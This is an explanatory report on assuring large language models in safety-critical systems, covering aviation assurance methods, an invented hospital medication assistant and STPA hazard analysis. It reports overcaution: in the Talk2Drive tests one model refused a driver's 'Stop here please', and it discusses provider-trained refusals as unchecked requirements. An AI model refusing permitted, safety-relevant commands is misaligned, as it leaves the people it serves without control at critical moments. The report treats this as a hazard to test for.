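# Assuring large language models and foundation models in safety-critical systems: methods and unsolved engineering problems

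## How critical systems are engineered and where language models enter them

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause other serious harm. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, infusion pumps and nuclear reactor protection systems. Before such a system goes into service, its builders have to show that it is safe enough. They need confidence justified by evidence and argument, which engineers call assurance. Engineers have long-standing assurance methods for conventional machinery and software, and newer ones for task-specific networks, which are neural networks trained on chosen data for one defined function, such as finding a runway in a camera image.

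Companies and hospitals have begun to put a different kind of neural network, the large language model (LLM), into critical settings. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Established assurance methods do not yet cover these models, and how to assure them is an unsolved engineering problem.

### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A small program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the program picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit. If x is the user's prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

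P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each token therefore depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose a drug order so far reads "give 5", and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "mg" and 0.01 to "mL". About one time in a hundred, the program will pick "mL", and the rest of the order will be based on that choice. The loop itself does not compare the order with the patient's chart. A wrong dose reads as fluently as a right one, and people in the field call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

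Engineers usually build randomness into language models so that the same input does not always give the same response, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and allied agencies. A developer can switch off random sampling and always take the most probable token, but that token can also be wrong.

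The probabilities come from training. The developer first adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and then trains it further to follow instructions. The model can then summarise a contract, write code or answer a medical question, though it wasn't built specifically for any of these tasks. This breadth makes it a foundation model, which is a model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. LLMs are one kind; others also take in images. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the near-synonym "general-purpose AI model" for a model whose creators did not explicitly consider the final system it would run in.

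Responsibility is then split between the provider, which trains the model, and the deployer, which builds it into a particular system, often with little knowledge of the training data and no control over it.

### The eight steps of traditional safety engineering

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who have both worked on critical software for decades, summarize the traditional process in eight steps. Their running example is an aircraft autopilot, including the altitude-hold mode that keeps the aircraft level at a chosen height.

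1. The engineers describe the environment: the airframe and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, the pilots, and any other system that the autopilot interacts with. Part of this is the operational domain, the stated conditions under which the system has to work.
2. They write the system requirements, which state what effect the system must have on that environment. In altitude-hold mode the autopilot must keep the aircraft within some range of the selected altitude. The requirement leaves open how.
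3. In hazard analysis they look for hazards, states of the system that can lead to harm in its surroundings. An autopilot that pitches the nose down without a command is one.
4. They set safety requirements, which constrain the system and fix acceptable failure rates. For the gravest failures the standard in civil aviation is that engineers do not expect the event even once in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. The requirements also demand defence in depth, so that no single fault can bring about a catastrophe.
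5. In requirements validation they check that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate every hazard. Remedies bring hazards of their own. If the engineers add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, they must then consider what happens when it fails, and they repeat the analysis until it settles.
6. They write the system specification, which describes how the system will work. For altitude hold it would say which sensors the autopilot reads, how it combines the readings and how it moves the control surfaces. Anyone who comes across a new danger while writing it reports the danger to the systems engineers, who may reopen step 5.
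7. They build the system and verify that the specification and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements. Some of this happens before release, through review, analysis and testing. Some can happen in flight, through a guard: a separate, usually simpler component that checks outputs or actions and can block them. The more critical the system, the more independent the verifiers must be of the developers.
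8. They assemble a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An authority can challenge it and then decide whether the aircraft may enter service. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the first safety cases in 1965, as Habli and colleagues recount, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that, as of December 2024, no accident of a modern aircraft had come from a failure of verification, step 7 of this process. They trace all the failures to step 5, and through it to mistakes in the environment description, the requirements, the hazard analysis or the organisation itself. Presumably they mean accidents in which the aircraft's own systems played a part. They give no count, so the claim rests on long experience in one industry.

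Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The safety work had not dealt with how likely a fault in one such sensor was or what hazards it would create. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Better testing of the code against its specification would not have helped much, because the specification allowed the software to push the nose down on one bad reading.

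The software verification behind aviation's good safety record is fairly elementary. Engineers use code review, testing and static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it), with very little mathematical proof. The process is slow and expensive, and it depends on engineers who understand in detail how the software works. Foundation models complicate it because nobody understands a trained model in that detail, and the model's provider does not know where others will use it.

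A component can be judged safe only for a particular use, because hazards lie in the environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software by itself, which it assesses only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Likewise, no one can say whether a language model is safe without specifying the system around it.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

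Engineers validate requirements by checking that they are the right ones, and verify a system by checking that it meets them. If the designers of an altitude-hold function forget that ice can block the altimeter's air intake, the function may pass every verification test and the aircraft may still fly into a hill.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns harm that a system may do to its environment, from security, which concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. An attack that makes a system hurt someone is a problem of both kinds. AI researchers often use "safety" far more loosely, for anything from biased answers to human extinction, but CISA and its partners restrict the word, as safety engineers do, to physical harm from the equipment under control.

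Reliability is the consistency with which a system does its job. For a system that acts continuously, engineers express it as a failure rate, which for catastrophic failures in aviation is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a system that answers requests, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails on a random request from its operational profile. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the requests and conditions the system meets in use. A reliable system can be dangerous if it consistently does the wrong thing. An autopilot that disconnects at the slightest doubt is unreliable, but it may be quite safe if it hands over to an alert pilot.

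A safety case has to establish both a limit on the failure rate and the assessors' confidence in that limit. For example, assessors might be 95% confident that an aircraft will have fewer than one failure in a billion hours. The limit describes the aircraft, while the 95% means that the assessors expect to be wrong about such claims one time in twenty.

### Language models already in critical settings

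Developers have proposed LLMs in cars for uses ranging from voice control of the entertainment system to steering. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) studied steering in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a driver's spoken command, passes the text to an LLM and runs the vehicle command the LLM selects. They tested four models in a sandbox, speaking 30 commands into a laptop for each.

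The fastest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 1.8 seconds from speech to command. A car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres in that time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, took 105 seconds on one command. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with an apology and a refusal. In another run, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the transcription was empty, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 selected a lane change to the left anyway. Newer models have replaced all four, and 30 commands are too few to estimate a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues aimed only to show that such failures can occur in this design, which is already useful for hazard analysis.

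In nuclear plants, generative AI is used further from the machinery. Diablo Canyon in California installed a tool from the startup Atomic Canyon in late 2024. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) described the tool as, for the time being, a way to help workers navigate technical documents. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the company and three industry bodies opened a successor called NIVA to plants across the US fleet on August 18, 2026. NIVA answers plain-language questions using regulations and technical reports, and finds records of earlier operating experience. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, is an early user, and a troubleshooting assistant is in development, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The present tools could cause harm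 only if a worker acted on a wrong answer. A troubleshooting assistant would bring the software closer to decisions about equipment.

CISA and its partners sort computing in industrial plants into levels, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine-learning models typically run at levels 0 to 3, while LLMs typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions, partly because they can hallucinate.

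Medicine has gone further. On January 6, 2026, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes the system as based on an LLM. The patient answers questions online, and the system recommends a renewal or refers the case to a clinician. It covers about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing a treatment. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. Later phases would relax this until doctors see only a sample of cases or those the system refers to them.

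In early results reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over five months, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Agreement rises to 97% under a more generous rule that requires only one of two physicians to accept the renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives later data for January to September, when the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds.

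Agreement rates also don't show whether the AI and the physicians had the information they needed, a gap that the eight steps would expose. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The physicians in the five-month study judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so if a blood test was missing, they could agree with the AI and both could be wrong. Checking for this belongs to steps 1 and 3, which cover environment and hazards, and requires people who know the clinic. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. Its chair, the family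 physician Alan Smith, has said that a patient's history or situation has often changed after six months.

After about three months, the state's office had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Outside testers who attacked the system did report potential vulnerabilities to the office. These are security vulnerabilities, but in a prescription service, exploiting them could well harm a patient.

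### An invented example: the medication assistant

Published accounts of real deployments rarely include enough detail to follow every step of assurance, so the example here is invented. The medication assistant is an LLM that reads patient notes in a hospital and drafts 2,000 medication orders a day. A pharmacist checks each draft before it takes effect. A provider trained the model for general use. The hospital, as the deployer, connected the model to its records, wrote the instructions and chose the screen the pharmacist uses.

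Its task is wider than Doctronic's because it drafts new orders, including doses, and works from free text, where a crucial allergy may appear in the middle of a long admission note. One hazard is a tenfold overdose that the pharmacist misses. Another is an omission, such as a needed anticoagulant missing from the draft, which leaves the pharmacist nothing on the screen to question. Even if only one draft in 10,000 contained a dangerous error, the pharmacists would face one about every five days, because they receive some 10,000 drafts in that time.

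## What carries over from the assurance of task-specific neural networks

A hospital that wants to show that the medication assistant is safe can start from existing methods for task-specific networks. The two most developed are AMLAS, from the University of York, and learning assurance, from Europe's aviation regulator. Both were designed for a team that chooses the data, trains the network and knows exactly what it is for. The hospital knows what its assistant is for, but another organisation chose the data and trained the model.

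### AMLAS and learning assurance

An engineer learns very little from reading a neural network's code, because the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers learned in training. Both methods therefore rely on evidence about how the team specified, trained and tested the network.

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide assurance into six stages: setting the scope, working out safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. They supply safety case patterns, which are outline arguments that a team fills in with its own evidence. The completed patterns form a safety case for one component, which becomes part of the safety case for the whole system.

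The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out learning assurance in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. The paper is guidance and not yet binding. Conventional aircraft development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each component down the left side, then verify the components, the systems and finally the aircraft up the right side. No line of code in a trained network corresponds to a requirement, so EASA adds a second V, which turns the process into a W. The first half of the W covers data, training and tests of the trained network. The second half covers turning that network into a program for the aircraft's computers and testing it again there.

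EASA (2026) has since released a third issue for comment, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present. The aviation industry is writing a matching standard, ED-324/ARP6983. As of June, it was due to be published at the end of 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

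### A runway detector from requirements to cockpit

Suppose a company wants approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images during the landing approach.

The team first uses the aircraft's needs to set requirements for how precisely the network must mark the runway's edges, how often it may miss the runway, and how it must react to an image unlike any it was built for. It then states the operating conditions, such as distance, approach angle, time of day, visibility and runway surface, along with camera properties such as blur and contrast. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats these definitions as central to learning assurance. The team also sets requirements for the data, including where the images come from and how accurate the labels must be.

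Next the team collects and labels images and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set that shares no image with the others. EASA requires the team to trace every image to its source and to be able to reproduce every processing step. The images must also cover the operating conditions. The team can check this by dividing each condition into ranges and counting the images in each combination. With ten ranges each for distance and angle, six for time of day, five for visibility and three for runway surface, there are 9,000 combinations, and the team looks for empty ones. This check can find gaps such as a shortage of images of wet runways at dusk. Experts still have to judge whether the set is complete, because nobody can list all the backgrounds against which a runway may appear.

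For the training stage the team records the network's design, the learning algorithm, the starting values and the training curves. It shows that training is repeatable, so that small changes in the data or the starting values don't produce a network with quite different behaviour. EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may do in service than it did in development. The classical bound is

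gap < √( [d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N ).

Here the gap is the error rate in service minus the error rate on the training images, N is the number of training images, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. With a d of one million, which is modest for a neural network, and 100 million images, the formula allows a gap of up to 23 percentage points. Reducing that limit to one point would take more than 120 billion images. The agency concedes that such bounds are usually too loose for large models, and accepts a bound calculated from the test set instead, which doesn't depend on the size of the network. If the team draws test images at random from the conditions of use, about 15,000 are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in service is at most one point above the rate in the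 test.

In verification, the team measures the network's performance on the test set, then checks whether sensor noise changes the output (stability) and how well the network handles snow, fog, images from outside the stated conditions and images designed to fool it (robustness). The tests must cover every pair of operating conditions, which in this example means 443 pairs of ranges. If the team corrects the network in response to the results, it may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

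Finally, the team converts the network to run on the aircraft's hardware, checks that the conversion has not changed the network's behaviour, and repeats the tests with the real cameras attached. It then archives the data, the tools and the network so that others can reconstruct the team's work.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional aviation assurance only up to level C, the middle of five criticality levels, for tasks such as classifying runway signs. The two higher levels cover functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. One obstacle to reaching those levels is that no finite test set can show that a network is correct for every possible image.

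Christensen and colleagues found a way round this for their own task, collision avoidance. Their two demonstration systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, already have tables that list the right advice for each combination of aircraft positions and movements on a grid. The network reproduces at least 97% of a table in the best designs, a small lookup table holds the remaining entries, and the researchers check every grid point. This works because a complete list of right answers exists, which nobody has for runway images, let alone for drug orders.

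### Upstream and downstream assurance

Researchers tried to carry these techniques over to LLMs soon after ChatGPT appeared. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models through the Lens of Verification and Validation* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed four groups of techniques: falsification and evaluation, verification, runtime monitoring, and regulation and ethical use. It found plenty of research on what goes wrong with LLMs, but few methods that were both rigorous and practical enough to show that a model meets its requirements. Safety engineers have since also asked which organisations are in a position to produce that evidence.

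According to Bloomfield and Rushby, two of their eight steps are difficult for all machine learning: specifying how the system works (step 6) and verifying it (step 7). Engineers don't know well enough how a trained network will behave in a particular case. The runway detector has this problem too. With foundation models, the first five steps, from describing the environment to validating the requirements, are also a problem. They need a context, but the provider builds the model for many contexts at once, so the deployer has to do them. For example, the provider couldn't have listed as a hazard the tenfold overdose that the pharmacist misses, because it knew nothing about the pharmacist.

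McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish downstream from upstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which examines a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people, while in a factory the most important protection for the same robot may be a way to disable it before maintenance. Upstream safety is the provider's work on the model itself, mostly testing what the model can do and controlling its most dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model may stay below every threshold and still confuse milligrams with micrograms. McDermid and colleagues point out that these thresholds are neither hazards nor failure modes in the downstream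 sense.

Assuring an LLM once, for all its deployers, seems infeasible. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 does let a supplier analyse a component without knowing the vehicle, as a "safety element out of context". In one case, the component was an electric motor that a manufacturer might mount at each wheel or only at the rear. Covering all the possible arrangements took more work than analysing one actual design, and an LLM has vastly more possible uses than a motor.

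Upstream evidence still has some value. Bloomfield and Rushby compare general software quality to the quality of the metal in an aircraft part, which engineers expect but which doesn't make the part safe. They suggest asking which general claims about a model would help deployers most. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, argue that general-purpose models can exceed the bounds of established, context-specific methods. For deployers of closed models, they draw on both upstream and downstream evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) also finds that earlier assurance work applies poorly to driving models that take instructions in words.

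### The same stages for the medication assistant

EASA's 2024 paper covers networks that a company buys ready-made. The buyer must still write requirements, state the operating conditions and build a test set. It may rely on the supplier's documents for most of the evidence about training, but it must meet the objectives itself where those documents fall short. This is workable for a runway detector because a dissatisfied buyer could train another, but a hospital can't train another LLM.

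It is unsettled whether, or how far, the aviation process will apply to LLMs. The 2024 paper covers only conventional machine learning. Rules proposed in November 2025 leave generative AI for later, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from the trade outlet Avionics and Testing Innovations. A personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft third issue brings LLMs into scope and would allow off-the-shelf models within strict limits on criticality. The stages are still a good checklist for a hospital, which aviation rules don't bind.

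#### Requirements

This is the part the hospital can do best. It knows its wards, pharmacists and drug list, so it can state the operational domain, look for hazards and say what a draft order must contain.

The hospital doesn't know which requirements the provider set. In learning assurance, any requirement that arises during training goes back to the safety engineers, who check it for new hazards. A provider that trains its model to refuse dangerous-looking requests has set such a requirement, and no hospital engineer has checked it. A requirement like this is probably why a model refused to stop the car in the Talk2Drive tests. The hospital can test for such refusals from outside, for example by requesting drafts for high-dose opioids in palliative care and counting each refusal as a failure.

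EASA tells buyers of a ready-made network to analyse and deactivate the functions they won't use. In an LLM, the same weights (the numbers set in training) produce drug orders, poems and computer code, so the ability to write poems can't be switched off separately. An instruction to write only drug orders is more input text, which the model may not follow. The hospital can restrict the input to notes from its own record system, and the drafts to a drug, dose, unit, route and frequency from fixed lists. These restrictions would block poems but would still allow a plausible wrong dose.

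#### Data selection

The hospital loses the most in tracing training data to requirements. Feakins and colleagues describe a fundamental shift for safety-critical industries, from data that engineers can trace throughout a system's life to web-scale text collected for predicting the next token. Even with full access to the text, the hospital couldn't trace any document to a dosing requirement, because no such requirement existed when the provider collected the documents. The text may include withdrawn guidelines, or doses for a preparation sold only in another country, and the hospital can't tell whether it does.

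The hospital can apply the data stage to its test set instead, which is what the agency expects of a buyer. It can trace each test note to a patient record, have pharmacists label the correct order, and count cases by ward, age, kidney function and note length to find gaps. As with image backgrounds, no set of categories captures every way a doctor may mention an allergy in free text. The hospital also can't compare its test set with the training data to check for overlap. Using notes written after the provider finished training, and never sent outside the hospital, is a fair substitute for that comparison.

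The hospital can also supply its current drug list with each note, so that the model's input includes the right dose from a source that someone maintains, though its output may still not reflect it. A good test set is evidence about the cases in it, whereas well-chosen training data gives some reason to expect good behaviour on untested cases that fall between them. Engineers have both kinds of evidence for the runway detector.

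#### Training

The hospital has no training curves or record of discarded versions, and it cannot repeat the training to check whether the resulting model is similar. A bound based on the VC dimension would be uninformative for a model with billions of parameters.

The bound from testing carries over unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the model's size or training. About 15,000 randomly chosen drafts, roughly a week of the medication assistant's output, would limit the gap between the error rates in testing and in service to one percentage point, just as 15,000 images would for the detector. In both cases, the test data must come from the operational profile, and neither the model nor its use may change afterwards. Someone must also judge whether each draft is wrong, which is harder than checking the outline of a runway. This bound is only a start, because one percentage point is 20 orders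 a day.

#### Verification

Performance, stability and robustness tests carry over, but stability and robustness are less clearly defined for text. For a camera, small disturbances such as sensor noise have a measurable size, and engineers can expect the output to stay the same. With text, the size of a change is a poor measure of its importance. Deleting one decimal point turns 5.0 mg into 50 mg, which should change the medication order, while rewording a whole paragraph may leave the correct order unchanged. Testers have to make the variations by hand or check each one. They might use the same history rearranged, with different abbreviations, or with a typing error in a drug name. If the model has built-in randomness, they also need to run every case several times.

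Coverage is the bigger loss. The detector's team could list all 9,000 combinations of its conditions, but a note of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to sort into categories few enough to test. The hospital can test every pair of the conditions it thought of, such as each ward with each class of drug, but it has to argue separately that it thought of the right conditions.

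#### Deployment

The detector's team tests its network twice, once after training and again on the aircraft's computer. A hospital that uses a model on the provider's servers tests only the running service. That is the version that matters, but the hospital doesn't control the test conditions. The provider may change the hardware, the surrounding software or the arithmetic precision, perhaps without telling anyone.

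EASA distinguishes ready-made models that the buyer converts for its own computer from those that arrive as finished software for a particular platform. A model that runs on someone else's server fits neither description. Running the model on board would also raise a problem. LLMs usually run on graphics processors, which have timing and interference effects that existing aviation guidance doesn't cover.

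The hospital can test the whole chain with its real records, screens and pharmacists. It can also store the model version, settings, instructions and input with each order, so an investigator can later see what the model received and returned.

Feakins and colleagues drew up a safety argument for an LLM that helps to steer a car. The part on the model's behaviour covers choosing a model, evaluating it and adding guardrails, in that order. It omits data and training, which are the middle stages of AMLAS and the W. They found the existing solutions incomplete at each of these three steps, and they expect monitoring and the choice of model to matter more as a result. This is consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby's general rule that where engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, another component has to compensate.

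### What to ask the provider

The agency lets a buyer rely on the supplier's documents for the training environment, generalisation bounds, training results, changes made after training, repeatability and stability. EASA (2026) adds broader questions in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. It notes there that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". For the medication assistant, the two lists suggest these questions:

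- For which uses did the provider design and test the model, and which does it advise against?
- What kinds of medical text did it train on, up to what date, and how did it filter them? Will it search the training data for the hospital's test cases?
- What did it train the model to refuse, avoid or prefer?
- How much did behaviour differ between training runs, and how much does it differ when a user repeats the same request?
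- Did it compress the model or lower the precision of its arithmetic after the tests it reports, and did it repeat the tests afterwards?
- How many errors did the model make on tasks like this one, in how many cases, and who decided what an error was?
- Which failures does it know about and has not fixed?
- How long will this exact version stay available, and how much warning will the hospital get before any change?
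- What may an independent assessor or a regulator inspect that the hospital may not?

Published documents answer only a few of these questions. McDermid and colleagues describe two from OpenAI. The 2024 system card for o1 rates the model's risk in areas such as cybersecurity and reports how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. The Model Spec sets out the rules and default behaviour OpenAI wants its models to follow, which helps with the question about refusals. Neither document is meant to give an error rate for drug orders or to trace training data to a requirement. In June 2026, Feakins and colleagues wrote that deployers still had minimal access to a model's technical specifications.

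A provider can easily agree in a contract to give notice of changes, but it has commercial reasons to keep its training data private, and it may not know the answers to several of the questions. Few organisations, for example, would train a very large model twice to measure the difference between the results. If the hospital can't get an answer, it should record an unsupported assumption in its safety case and design the rest of the system to allow for the possibility that the assumption is false.

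### Closed and open-weight models

The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though its provider may still keep the training data secret.

| What the hospital wants to show | Closed model on the provider's servers | Open-weight model on the hospital's computers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one it tested | It relies on the provider's version label | It keeps a copy and compares the files |
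| The hardware and software match those in the tests | The provider decides | The hospital decides |
| An investigator can rerun an old case | Only while the provider offers that version | For as long as the hospital keeps the model and its software |
| The network's internal activity looks normal | The hospital usually sees only the output | Full access, but few methods turn it into evidence |
| The training data suited the task | No access | Usually no access |
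| Training is repeatable | The hospital can't check | The hospital can't afford to check |

With open weights, deployers can again do most of the assurance work of the deployment stage, but very little of the work of the data and training stages. Feakins and colleagues also see open weights as only a partial remedy, because the range of possible inputs and outputs stays as wide as before and deployers can't make targeted changes during training. The hospital also takes on work the provider would otherwise do, such as running and securing the servers. If the best closed model makes fewer dosing errors, the hospital has to weigh that advantage against having better records of a weaker open model.

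An open-weight model also lets the hospital train it further on the hospital's own orders (fine-tuning), though this can unintentionally change other behaviour. In EASA's scheme, a company that trains a ready-made network further must meet nearly all the data and training objectives for the new round. The hospital could do that, because it would choose and label the orders itself. It would then have a complete record of the new examples, perhaps a few thousand, but still couldn't inspect the web-scale data used in the original training.

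## Defining the task, the operating conditions and what counts as failure

The hospital is responsible for defining the medication assistant's task. It states the intended function and the excluded uses, describes the operational domain, looks for hazards, turns them into safety requirements, and defines which outputs count as failures and how serious each one is. A mistake in these definitions affects every later test, because the tests check the model against them.

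### Intended use

Werner and colleagues developed a procedure for the first steps in EASA's guidance. Developers list the system's users and what each wants to do with it. They describe how people do the job today, why that falls short and what will change. They then divide the tasks between people and the system and write usage scenarios. Next, they define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the trained component. The component's domain gives the range and distribution of each parameter.

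The hospital might write that the assistant drafts medication orders for adult inpatients on general wards, using the notes of the current admission, and that a pharmacist checks every draft. It might exclude chemotherapy, children and questions from staff. Exclusions need more care with an LLM than with a runway detector. The detector can only find runways, but the assistant will probably give a fluent answer if a nurse types in a question about an infusion rate.

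A narrow purpose also makes the later steps easier. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) limit the method in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* to agents (LLMs that act through software tools) built for one task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent with a wide scope.

### Operating conditions for cameras and for text

The operating conditions for a camera system are mostly measurable. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses an aircraft system that alerts the pilot to No Entry signs during taxiing. The aircraft moves at up to 30 knots and brakes at up to 6 m/s², and the pilot reacts in three seconds. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. At full speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for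 the system to detect the sign. Engineers can also specify ranges for light and rain, and use instruments to check whether the aircraft is within them.

According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), such ranges are still an approximation, and the tree-shaped breakdowns of conditions common in the car industry are too simple for a complex domain.

Free text is harder because the properties that matter can't be measured on a scale. A program can count the words in a note, but someone has to read it to notice that two entries contradict each other, that a doctor copied a paragraph from last year's admission, or that "penicillin allergy" follows the words "no evidence of". Ranges also help engineers reason about untested cases. If a detector works at 60 metres and at 80, they have some reason to expect it to work at 70, but they can't reason this way about medical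 notes because there is no obvious halfway point between two of them.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines the operating domain by how the system is used rather than by the text it receives. Its proposed categories include the field of application, the people involved and their roles, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, and characteristics such as age and disability. These categories help analysts identify hazards, but they don't determine whether a particular note is inside the domain.

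*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats use as a weighted mixture of subject areas. It set the weights by the sizes of benchmark datasets because it lacked data from real use, but those sizes are not evidence of what any actual user does. A hospital could set better weights by counting last year's drug orders by ward and type of drug.

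Another idea is to train a second network to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) rules this out for its own method, because the second network would also need an operational domain and assurance.

For the medication assistant, a mixture of these approaches might look like this:

| Condition | Limit | Who or what can check it |
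|---|---|---|
| Patient | 18 or older, on a listed ward | A program, from the patient record |
| Kidney function | A test result from the past 48 hours | A program, from the laboratory system |
| Drug | On the hospital's list, excluding chemotherapy | A program, from the list |
| Note | In English, up to 6,000 words | A program, fairly reliably |
| Allergies | The note agrees with the allergy list | Someone who reads both |
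| History | The text describes the patient's present state | Someone who knows the patient |

The hospital can have ordinary software withhold drafts when one of the first four conditions fails, but checking the last two requires a reader. It would be more practical to accept contradictory notes as part of the domain, put plenty of them in the test set, and require the assistant to flag contradictions to the pharmacist. Handling contradictions then becomes a requirement, which the hospital can at least test.

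### Finding hazards with STPA

Some traditional hazard analysis starts from a machine's parts and how often each breaks. Khlaaf argues that this suits hardware, which fails at random as it wears or suffers damage, but not software or trained models, whose failures come from their design and recur under the same conditions.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), set out in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), instead starts from how a system is controlled. A controller, either a person or a machine, acts on a process and uses feedback to form a picture of it. Accidents happen when that picture is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during descent. The vibration triggers a touchdown signal, so the computer treats the craft as landed and switches off the thrusters in mid-air, even though no part has broken.

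The first of STPA's four steps is to list the losses that must not happen and the hazards that could lead to them. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, a radiotherapy study, the hazards include treating the wrong patient, giving the wrong dose and delaying treatment. The medication assistant's list would be much the same, but it would also include failure to order a needed drug.

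In the second step, the team draws the control structure. The assistant sends drafts to the pharmacist, who approves, edits or rejects them, and a nurse gives the drug. Notes and test results flow back to the assistant and, through the screen, to the pharmacist. The drawing should also include the provider, which can change the model.

The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six possibilities, which here yields the following for the action "send a draft order":

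| Possibility | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | No anticoagulant after a hip replacement |
| Incorrect | A dose ten times too high |
| Mistimed | A draft that arrives after the patient needed the drug |
| Wrong sequence | A new anticoagulant that starts before the old one stops |
| Prolonged | An antibiotic with no end date |
| Stopped early | A long-term steroid that ends abruptly instead of tapering off |

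Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. The tenfold overdose might start with a decimal point lost in a scanned letter. The pharmacist might then approve it because the patient's weight is in another window, or because the previous 300 drafts were all correct. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* looks for similar causes, including incomplete feedback, misleading explanations and automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. The medication assistant could also fail in a way similar to the false touchdown signal. If the allergy check times out and the screen shows no warning, the pharmacist may take this to mean that the patient has no allergies.

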